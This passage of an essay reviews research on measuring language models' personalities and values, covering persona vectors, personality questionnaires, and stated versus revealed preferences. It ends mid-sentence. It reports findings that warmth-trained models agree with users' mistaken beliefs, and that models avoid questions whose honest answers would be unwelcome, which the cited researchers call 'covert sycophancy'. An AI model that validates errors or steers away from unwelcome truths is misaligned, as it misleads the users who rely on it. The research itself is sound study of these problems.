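But the default assistant may be a role too. *Persona cartography*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses the "persona selection model", the view that a model learns to produce many characters during its initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training selects and refines one of them. The Assistant Axis is consistent with this view, since it places the default assistant at one end of a range of characters, near the analyst and the engineer. The same weights can produce all of these characters, so if the default assistant is also a role,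 it would be more accurate to attribute the friendliness to the assistant than to the model.

I doubt that much hangs on this for trait profiles.

Users will meet the character that a model returns to when nobody asks for a different one, and they want a profile to describe that character. The profile needs to state that it applies to the default settings. Traits can also spread between a role and the default character, as when goblin metaphors appeared outside ChatGPT's "Nerdy" setting.

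Researchers have also looked for traits inside models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a pipeline that takes a trait and a short description of it, then finds a pattern of internal activity that controls the trait. According to Lambert, the software writes system prompts that encourage the trait and others that suppress it, then takes the difference between the model's average activity under the two sets. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

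Lambert also describes a study by Feng and colleagues, who extracted vectors for both ends of each of psychologists' "Big Five" dimensions, such as outgoing and solitary. The vectors for opposite ends pointed in nearly opposite directions (a similarity of −0.84 for outgoing and solitary, where −1 is exactly opposite), and those for different dimensions were mostly unrelated. This resembles discriminant validity, but the researchers got the vectors by telling a model to act in a certain way. The vectors are therefore good evidence that the model represents outgoing behaviour internally, but weak evidence that it is outgoing by default. To link these representations to default behaviour, researchers could check whether models with higher trait scores also show more of the matching activity when they have no special instructions.

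### Warmth training and prediction

Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model's manner can affect more than style. They trained five models to sound warmer and tested whether the models made more factual errors.

The training data came from 3,667 responses in 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote each response to be warmer, with instructions to keep its exact meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten responses. To measure warmth, they used an older language model to calculate whether each response was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models' responses warmer.

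The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Error rates ranged from 4% to 35% before the training and rose afterwards by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers then added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the same questions.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
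|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than most of these averages. The averages are a better guide to the typical effect.

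Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so most had not become less capable in general. Their responses were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so this kind of training doesn't by itself cause the damage.

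The result is useful for construct validity because the researchers had a reason to expect it. People who want to seem warm often soften the truth or avoid contradicting others, and language models learn from text written by people. If warmth in models is linked to similar behavior, warm models should do worse when a correct answer means contradicting someone, especially someone who is sad. The results roughly matched this prediction. The study also makes factual correctness a less clear-cut case, because most of the models kept their scores on standard capability tests but still gave more wrong answers in conversation. Those extra errors may reflect a tendency rather than a lack of knowledge.

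The training may have taught more than warmth. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten messages by hand to see whether they kept their original content, and their description of warm language includes "validating language". A model that learns to validate users will agree with some of their mistakes. This could explain the errors on questions with mistaken beliefs, but it is a weaker explanation for the questions alone, where errors rose by 7.4 points although there was no stated belief to validate.

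The link between warmth and errors may also depend on how developers train models to be warm. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around safety training. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that warm and original models refused a standard set of harmful requests at similar rates. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the training conversations so that disagreeable users received warm but calming replies, to test whether the weakness comes from empathy itself or from how researchers build the data. If models can learn to be both warm and firm, a high warmth score will predict errors only among models without this training.

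Making a model warmer and counting its errors, as this experiment did, does not show that existing models with higher warmth scores make more errors. Researchers could test that with the ten models that Findeis and colleagues profiled, by correlating friendliness scores with error rates when users state mistaken beliefs. With ten models, the correlation would have to be about 0.63 to pass a standard significance test, and models from the same family are not fully independent, so a convincing study would need several dozen models.

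Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a system prompt asking for warmth could reduce accuracy, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users stated mistaken beliefs. A wrong answer affects the user the same way whether the warmth came from the weights or from a prompt.

### Personality as a name for style

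Many people who call a response profile a personality don't mean to claim anything about roles or wider behaviour. Findeis and colleagues want a convenient name for how responses differ, and they argue that these differences are worth studying separately from human personality. Standard personality tests don't cover formatting, verbosity, refusals or follow-up questions, all of which matter to people who use chatbots. A profile in this sense needs only reliable labels and a clear statement of the prompts.

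Cronbach and Meehl allow for constructs of this kind, which they call inductive summaries and which group observable behaviours without proposing a hidden cause. An inductive summary still involves a prediction, because going beyond a list of observed cases means guessing that new ones will be similar. "GPT-5.1-Chat writes short, plain answers to general chat prompts" is an example. A developer could rely on it when choosing a model, and could discover that it was wrong by trying more prompts.

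The drawback is that readers don't always keep to the modest reading. "Friendly" and "confident" usually describe people, so readers may expect loyalty or competence that a judge's label can't establish. "Uses a friendlier tone than GPT-4o" is clumsier than "is friendly", but it states the comparison and doesn't suggest that the model will take the user's side.

Calling a response profile a personality is more useful for some traits than for others. Bold text has few known consequences beyond how a page looks, so calling it part of a personality adds nothing to a count of how often a model uses it. Warmth is plausibly linked to other behavior, and researchers have begun to test predictions based on those links, though those predictions could still fail. Sycophancy matters more than either, but there is evidence that it changes with the preceding conversation, so a single score could be seriously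 misleading. A developer would learn more from separate scores for users who are right, users who are wrong and users who are upset.

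## Personality questionnaires and observed behaviour

An older way to measure a model's personality is to give it a questionnaire written for people and score its answers, which psychologists call self-reports. This takes little compute because it needs no judge model or comparison responses, but it only helps a developer if the self-reports match how the model responds to users.

Most researchers use an inventory of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short statements, such as "is talkative". The researcher typically shows the model one statement at a time and tells it to reply with a single digit, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Some statements are reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing with them counts against the trait. "Is reserved" is reverse-keyed for extraversion,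 so the researcher subtracts that answer from 6. A model that answers 4 to "is talkative" and 2 to "is reserved" has an average extraversion score of (4 + (6 − 2))/2 = 4 on these two statements.

### The case for human questionnaires

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two personality inventories and 11 tests of related qualities. They checked the scores for reliability and construct validity, much as a psychologist would for a new test. Contreras, who reviews this research, reports correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90 supporting the scores' validity for the largest models trained to follow instructions.

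Serapio-García's team also wrote prompts that assigned a personality to a model, and these prompts shifted the model's later writing in the expected direction. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that such prompts also affect benchmark results. Serapio-García says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that the team's framework can test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour.

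The prompting results show that one instruction can change both a model's questionnaire answers and its other text. They are weaker evidence about models without such an instruction, because two models could by default score differently on a questionnaire's measure of agreeableness and still write equally agreeably.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, tried to get closer to behaviour by replacing self-descriptions with choices. They began with 71 statements from two human questionnaires, the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then wrote five scenarios for each, producing an 8,000-question test called TRAIT. In one scenario, someone who walks to clear their mind has invited friends along, and the walks have become social instead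 of peaceful. Two of the four answers suit an extravert, such as keeping the social walks, and two suit an introvert, such as walking alone. Two psychology professionals identified the intended level of the trait for 97.5% of a sample of 200 items.

Across eight models, TRAIT avoided some of the BFI's problems. When models could answer freely, they refused 54% of the BFI's questions but only 3% of TRAIT's questions on the same five traits. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 62% of the BFI answers and 34% of the TRAIT answers. Rewording the questions changed 23% of the BFI answers and 25% of the TRAIT answers.

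The five scenarios for each description also show how much the models' choices depended on the situation. For agreeableness, the five answers split three to two in 52% of cases. Coin tosses would split that way 62.5% of the time, so a model's answer in one scenario only modestly predicted its answer in the next. The models were much more consistent on narcissism, where all five answers agreed in 61% of cases.

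Choices and self-descriptions can also differ. Contreras cites a 2024 experiment in which Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the BFI and 5 out of 5 on a scenario. All of these models are now old, so their refusal rates and scores are only of historical interest, but the difference between formats has appeared again in 2026 models.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

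A model that answers 4 to both "is talkative" and "is reserved" scores (4 + 2)/2, or 3, for extraversion, because "is reserved" is reverse-scored. A model that answers 3 to both also scores 3. The first model's answers contradict each other, but its score looks like that of an ordinary respondent in the middle of the scale.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured this kind of contradiction. After reversing the reverse-keyed answers, they calculated

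$$\text{agree bias} = \bar{s}_{\text{normal}} - \bar{s}_{\text{reversed}}$$

where the two terms are the average scores on normally keyed and reverse-keyed statements. The first model above has an agree bias of 4 − 2 = 2. A consistent respondent's bias is near zero, and so was the average for about a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of about 1.5. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than 89% of the people's.

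The team then had each model answer another Big Five questionnaire as 100 different personas. When people take this questionnaire, their answers form five groups, because someone who agrees with one statement about extraversion tends to agree with the others. None of the three models reproduced the five groups under any of the prompts.

Cronbach's alpha, a standard reliability statistic, did not reveal this failure. Alpha is high when the answers to a trait's statements rise and fall together, and Llama 2 scored 0.94 in one version of the test, above the human figure of 0.87. But alpha only indicates reliability if the statements share a single underlying trait. An index of how well the answers fitted that assumption was 0.49 for Llama 2 and 0.79 for humans, both below the usual standard of 0.95. When the researchers allowed three sub-traits within each trait, the human figure rose to 0.90,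 close to the standard, while no model got above 0.61.

Sühr and colleagues concluded that these questionnaires can't measure personality in the models they tested. They suggested that Serapio-García's team had better results because it used a longer questionnaire and because its PaLM models may have been better at simulating a range of people. The three models Sühr's team tested date from 2023, and agree bias may have shrunk since then. In Contreras's questionnaire for 2026 models, the gap between normal and reversed statements was at most 0.22, although two of the five scales kept few reversed statements.

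### Changing the order of the questions

A self-report is also hard to interpret if it depends on how the researcher asks. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reports that three prompts with the same meaning produced significantly different scores for the same model, as did reversing the answer scale.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in their main experiments and six others in an experiment on reasoning. They gave the models the BFI and the Short Dark Triad with the questions in 250 different orders. To remove other sources of variation, they set each model to always give its most probable answer. Larger models were more consistent, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had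 a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

A model would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if it moved its answer by one point in one run out of ten. This variation is small for a single question, and averaging over a trait's statements should reduce it unless the answers all shift in the same direction. It matters most when two models' scores are close. Tosato's team adds that large models gave more extreme scores than most people do, and a model that is already answering 5 has less room to vary.

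Steps that might be expected to steady the answers had mixed effects:

- **Reasoning before answering** usually made the answers more variable, because a model could argue its way to different conclusions in different runs.
- **Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation** made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much more variable. The four larger models became more consistent.
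- **Rewriting the statements for language models** made no significant difference. For example, "is depressed, blue" became "focuses on negative aspects".

Sensitivity to question order also varies by model. In *CAPE* (2025), reordering the questions left the profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stable but shifted those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B a lot.

Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. They acknowledge that they measured only answers to questionnaires, which can't support so broad a conclusion. Self-reports can also be steadier than behaviour. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play assigned personas in long conversations and scored them at turns 6 and 18. For the most intense personas, the models' self-ratings rose by 0.20 points on average, while observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending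 on the wording of the prompt.

Researchers still use questionnaires to check whether a prompt has given a model the intended personality. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) does this for simulated social networks, but cautions that a personality confirmed by questionnaire may not last through a long interaction.

### A questionnaire about how language models behave

When a model's Big Five scores don't match its behaviour, the reason may be that the Big Five traits describe how people differ, and models may differ in other ways. Contreras tested this by writing 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios with four options.

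In early 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras looked for groups of statements on which models' ratings rose and fell together, and kept 100 statements in five groups:

- **Responsiveness**: adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging.
- **Deference**: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- **Boldness**: being original, confident and opinionated.
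- **Guardedness**: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- **Verbosity**: adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

The questionnaire did well on the usual internal checks. The same five groups appeared in both halves of the data, alpha was at least 0.93 for each, and models' scores correlated at 0.965 or higher between runs. Those runs repeated the same wording in a fresh conversation, so they don't contradict the instability that Tosato's team found when it changed the order. None of the five scores correlated statistically significantly with any Big Five trait after Contreras corrected for the number of tests.

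To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts that gave the models a chance to show the five qualities without requiring them. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. Each of the three judge models described earlier rated all the responses except those from its own company's models, and the 151 paid raters rated 300 of them. The table shows how the three sources correlate across the 25 models.

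| Quality | Self-reports and people | Self-reports and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed moderately well, but the models' self-reports barely correlated with people's ratings. Noise in the human ratings is not enough to explain this. When a measure has reliability *r*, its correlation with anything else should not exceed about √*r*. The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, which allows a correlation of up to 0.79, but their correlation with the self-reports was −0.14. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's self-report placed it slightly below the average model in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations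 above average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its ratings were less reliable (0.31), which limited the possible correlation to about 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that limit. But the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so chance could explain the result. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12) and predicted unrequested offers of help somewhat better (0.35). If it tracks anything, it is probably the padding that people notice rather than length itself.

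The intervals for the other qualities are also wide. The one for boldness reaches 0.47, so a moderate link is still possible. The mean is firmer evidence because its interval is narrower, from −0.07 to 0.18.

The change of format may explain part of the gap. The models' rankings on statements and on scenarios about the same tendency were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model may answer a survey differently from how it answers a user, and Contreras did not test other formats, such as forced choices. Still, a developer who uses a questionnaire wants to know how the model responds to users, so a mismatch between formats is a problem whatever its cause.

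### When self-reports did predict behaviour

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, so Kocielnik and colleagues tried narrower questions. They drew on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which psychologists use to predict a particular action from a person's attitude to it, perceived social pressure, sense of control and intention. Where a Big Five statement might be about being cautious in general, the narrower version is about intending to flip cards carefully in this card game. In people, such intentions correlate with the behaviour at about 0.47.

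For each of the 11 models and four tasks described earlier, the researchers correlated self-reports with behaviour across the 54 conditions. They never told a model to act as it had said it would. The table gives correlations for intention, except for honesty, where it gives them for attitude.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
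| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within the same conversation, the correlations for the first three tasks averaged 0.40, which is within the range for people. Big Five scores had much weaker correlations with those tasks, none higher than 0.07. Including implicit bias lowers the 0.40 average to 0.25, because the correlation for that task was negative. A model made more stereotyped associations in the settings where it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik's team compares this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias can backfire.

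The same-conversation results may partly reflect priming, since answering the questionnaire can lead a model to behave consistently with its answers. When the questionnaire and the task were separated, the correlation between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

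Assigning the models personas generally made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it. On honesty, the correlation between the two fell further, from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its chatbot a persona could therefore see a distinctive and stable questionnaire profile without a matching change in the chatbot's behaviour.

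Some evidence from models' internal activity suggests that a question can alter what it is meant to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used patterns of internal activity to track four states, including wellbeing and interest, in eight small models over ten-turn conversations. They also asked each model to rate the same states from 0 to 9. Where the ratings and internal activity were significantly and positively linked, activity before the question explained 2% of the variation in ratings, and activity after it explained 13.6%. The question shifted the activity by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last response shifted it just as much. These were passing states rather than traits, and the models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to questionnaires given to larger models.

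### Why the two June 2026 studies differ

Contreras compares models with one another, while the correlations in Kocielnik's study are across different settings of the same model. The two methods can give opposite results, as in this invented example from a card game.

| Model and setting | Self-rated caution (1 to 5) | Cards flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, setting 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Model A, setting 2 | 5 | 16 |
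| Model B, setting 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Model B, setting 2 | 3 | 6 |

Flipping more cards is riskier. Each model flips fewer cards in settings where it rates itself more cautious, so its self-reports predict its own behaviour perfectly. But model A flips more cards than model B in every setting, even though it also rates itself more cautious in every setting. Someone who used the questionnaire to choose the more cautious model would therefore pick A, the model that takes more risks.

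The studies also count different things as behaviour. A card game or a staged test of conformity gives an exact score, but differs from how most people use chatbots. Contreras used open-ended replies to ordinary prompts and asked people what they noticed. This is closer to normal use, but it is noisier and relies on only 20 prompts.

For trait profiles, I would give more weight to Contreras, because a profile also compares models on the text they write for users. Kocielnik's study is the better guide for a developer with one model and one well-defined task. It suggests asking about that task specifically, in a separate conversation, and checking against some real behaviour that the answers predict it in the right direction. Neither study found that broad questions, asked in a separate conversation, predicted much.

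Nobody has yet combined the two designs. That would mean asking many models narrow questions about a task in one conversation, observing them do the task in another, and checking whether the models rank in the same order on both. It would take more models than either of the two studies had, since Contreras estimates that about 50 models are needed to confirm a correlation of 0.40.

### Self-reports as a check on a trait profile

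The gap between self-report and behaviour matters when someone wants a quick way to confirm a profile, though it doesn't directly affect Feedback Forensics scores. Suppose a judge model rates one chatbot as more engaging than another, and the chatbots' questionnaire answers match that rating. Two independent methods would then seem to have reached the same result.

Contreras's results for responsiveness show why that agreement can mislead. The self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. If all three measures reflected a single quality, we would expect the self-reports to correlate with people's ratings at about 0.31 (0.53 × 0.59) or higher. With only 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance, and the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (*p* = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). But differences in length, formatting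 and exclamation marks did not explain the correlation between the self-reports and the judges' ratings, which rose to 0.67 after Contreras adjusted for them.

One possible reason is that companies train both the judges and the rated models towards a similar idea of a good assistant. A judge might then reward the qualities that models tend to claim, even when people reading the same responses don't see those qualities.

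Consistent answers do not show that a questionnaire is accurate, since Contreras's questionnaire passed every internal reliability check and still failed to predict the personality people saw. A developer who can afford only one check on a profile should have people rate a sample of responses. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out what a chatbot will tell users who ask about its character, which matters if those users believe the answer.

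## What a model's own choices show about its values

A chatbot can tell users that it values honesty and still withhold a fact that would upset them. If a model does value honesty, we should be able to predict what it will do when honesty conflicts with another value, such as kindness or privacy. Stylistic choices rarely involve such conflicts, so knowing that a model favours headings or emoji doesn't help us predict what it will do in a dilemma.

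The trait profiles from Findeis and colleagues therefore contain little evidence about values. A few of their 40 traits are more closely related to values than the rest, including "reinforces user's beliefs more" and "includes more ethical considerations". But Arena voters showed no overall preference about ethical considerations, and the label for agreeing with a user "even if factually incorrect" rarely applied. Even a high score on such a trait wouldn't establish what a model values, since a model can write a paragraph about ethics and then recommend the dishonest option.

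Researchers who study values use another kind of preference data, in which the model chooses. Each record still contains two options and a verdict, but the options are values, actions or tasks. The formulas that rank chatbots by people's votes can also rank these options by the model's choices. Like economists studying people, researchers distinguish a model's stated preferences (what it says it prefers) from its revealed preferences (what it picks when it must choose).

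### Sixteen values, in the abstract and in dilemmas

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares stated and revealed preferences for 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity. The list is based on the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

To find stated preferences, researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare two values at a time, with questions such as which was more important or which should take precedence. They asked about each of the 120 possible pairs in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions.

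To measure revealed preferences, the researchers began with 1,040 yes-or-no questions about AI risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each one into ten detailed dilemmas, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of these. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The model being tested has to choose between two actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that support each action, so reporting the fraud counts as a win for truthfulness and a loss for protection. The researchers used these wins and losses to calculate an Elo score for each value, then ranked the values from 1 to 16.

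| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between stated and revealed preferences | −0.12 | −0.32 |
| Consistency of stated preferences across five wordings | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Consistency of revealed preferences across five kinds of setting | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked about it and 1st in the dilemmas. The correlations between stated and revealed rankings are negative, but with only 16 values, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.50 in either direction to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the rankings look unrelated rather than reversed. Consistency, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, is higher for revealed preferences, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The stated figure measures the effect of rewording a short question, while the revealed figure measures the effect of changing the setting, for example from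 healthcare to education.

The team also ran the dilemmas on more than 20 models and found differences that a style profile would miss. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report it to human overseers, and the other two did not.

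### Letting the model decline to choose

In Chiu's questions, the model always had to choose one option, even if it had no firm preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) used the same values and dilemmas with 24 models in *Mind the Gap*, but in some conditions they also let the models answer that both options were equal or that it depended. They dropped these neutral answers before ranking the values.

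| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the second row is plausibly because allowing neutral answers removes many weak comparisons and leaves the pairs on which the model has a firm preference. If a model ranks justice and truthfulness about equally, a forced answer still counts as a full win for one of them, and the order of the options may decide which. Models chose the neutral options in 48% to 100% of the abstract questions.

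The new questions may also have helped because they describe the two values as in conflict, as they are in a dilemma. Most of Chiu's wordings only ask which value is more important.

The correlation in the third row drops mainly because few choices remain. Versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. Mahajan's team excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was neutral in 98% of the dilemmas would still be included, and its ranking of 16 values would be based on 60 choices. With so few choices, a correlation near zero is weak evidence that the model acts against its stated values.

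The size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences therefore depends heavily on the method, and a single figure for it means little without the answer options. Not every neutral answer shows a lack of values, either. Someone who says "it depends" about honesty and protection may have a clear rule, such as telling the truth unless a life is at stake, and dropping their answer would discard that rule.

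The best method depends on how people will use the model. If an AI agent can pause and ask a person, the test should also let it abstain. If an agent must act within seconds, its forced choices matter even when they reflect no deep preference.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in the system prompt and telling the model to choose the action that the highest-ranked value supported. This helped a few small models, including Gemma-3-4B, but it often lowered the correlation, and did so consistently for the Claude models.

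The scoring makes this result harder to interpret. The instruction was to consider only the top value on each side, but the Elo calculation credits every value on the winning side, so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would not reproduce its stated ranking exactly. The models may also have disagreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about which values supported which action. Still, following the instruction perfectly should usually have raised the correlation, so the failures suggest that a list of 16 priorities is a poor way to control a model's choices.

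### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's choice to expose fraud in a written dilemma is only hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "revealed" for choices that have consequences for the chooser, and criticise an earlier study for relying on hypothetical cases. By their standard, the answers to Chiu's dilemmas are still stated preferences, though about much more specific situations.

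Twenty models from ten companies made a series of choices between two tasks. Each model named its choice on the first line of its response and then had to start work on that task.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Three kinds of task were tedious (temperature conversion, alphabetical sorting and Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks that required the same amount of output. This gap grew with general capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that did not reason, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

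Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the models might instead be avoiding mistakes. Each tedious task had correct answers, and a longer list gives a model more chances to get one wrong, whereas a metaphor has no correct answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a tedious task that models almost never get wrong, such as copying a short list of words.

In the next experiment, the model chose between two questions and had to answer the one it picked. The researchers took 180 real questions from the website Quora, in nine categories, and added 20 of their own in a category called "leisure". To create these, they first let models write about anything they liked. The models mostly wrote contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. Llama 3.3 70B then worked out what question could have prompted each essay.

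Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all the others. Explaining concepts came next, and all 20 models avoided recommending products and making ethical judgements. The most and least popular categories were typically more than 600 Elo points apart, so a model would choose the most popular over the least popular about 97% of the time.

"Leisure" is a loaded name for this result. The models preferred questions that lead to the kind of text they already produce without direction, possibly because such text is easy for them to generate. In addition, a language model wrote all the leisure questions, although the researchers told it to imitate the casual style of real users. A fairer comparison would include machine-written questions in the other nine categories.

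Models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which is the finding closest to a conflict of values. It came from a larger set of 514 questions, which the models labelled for 15 features. With the other features held constant, having an unwelcome honest answer lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points on average, giving it a 14% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar question. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy" and suggest that training may have taught models to avoid unwelcome truths instead of flattering people openly.

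This hypothesis is reasonable, but a model that prefers another question has not misled anyone. It may still answer honestly when it has no choice of question, as in most conversations. The labels are also uncertain, since the 20 models agreed only moderately about which questions had which features (an alpha of 0.57). To test for sycophancy, researchers could assign the avoided questions to the same models and check whether the answers leave out the unwelcome part.

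In the last experiment, models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of economically valuable work. They preferred professional, scientific and technical work and tended to avoid real estate, retail and finance. The researchers cut off each response at 300 tokens (short pieces of text) to save money, so the models began these tasks but didn't finish them. The models had no information about the limit when they chose.

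Requiring a model to do the task it chooses makes its choices more informative than statements alone, because it can't name one task and do the other. But this doesn't show that the model had anything at stake. When economists attach real consequences to people's choices, they can assume that people care about money or effort. It is much less clear whether producing another thousand words burdens a model. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

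Even so, many of these dispositions look more like tastes than values. An accountant can dislike filing without objecting to it on principle. Wang and colleagues also argue that many of the preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't explain them, but they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so the origin of the preferences is largely a guess.

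### Choosing which trait to express

The experiment in *Open Character Training* is somewhere between a style profile and a test of values. Maiya and colleagues wanted to know how training a model on a written character changes the traits it tends to adopt, without relying on the model's description of itself.

For each answer, the researchers drew two traits at random from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one of them without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's message, and a judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, decided which trait it had adopted. After 25,000 answers, the researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait. On average, each trait appeared about 333 times, but each pair only about twice.

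These scores compare many traits within one model, unlike the strengths in Feedback Forensics. A high score for "formal" means that the model adopts formality more readily than most other traits. That model may still be less formal than another model with a lower score.

Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B tended to choose methodical and formal traits, Llama 3.1 8B a colloquial one, and Gemma 3 4B excitable and anxious ones. The average rank correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" character, so training on the same written character made their choices much more alike. Training also made models less likely to adopt opposing traits that the written character had not mentioned. For example, training on the "loving" character reduced arrogance.

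This is good evidence that training changed the models' manner broadly, but the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the example answers that taught the models their new characters. It may therefore recognise a trait most easily when a model expresses it the way GLM would. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based classifiers may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend checks with human raters and other judges.

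It is also unclear whether the models were choosing. If a model ignored the instruction and answered as usual, the judge would still pick the trait that fitted better, and the score would measure the model's default style. The researchers used three wordings, which told the model to adopt the trait it would most like, the one that felt most like itself, or one at random. The random wording is a useful control because, if it gives much the same ranking as the others, the scores probably reflect habit more than any response to being told to pick the trait the model would most like.

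Most of the traits on the list describe a model's manner, so the method reveals little about what a model would give up for honesty. Researchers could adapt it by pairing traits that call for different answers to a particular prompt. For example, "frank" and "comforting" lead to similar answers about a recipe but different ones about a failed business plan.

### Order and wording

A model can make regular choices for reasons that have nothing to do with the options. Wang and colleagues found that some models strongly favoured whichever task came first or second. They shuffled the order and added a term for position, α, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

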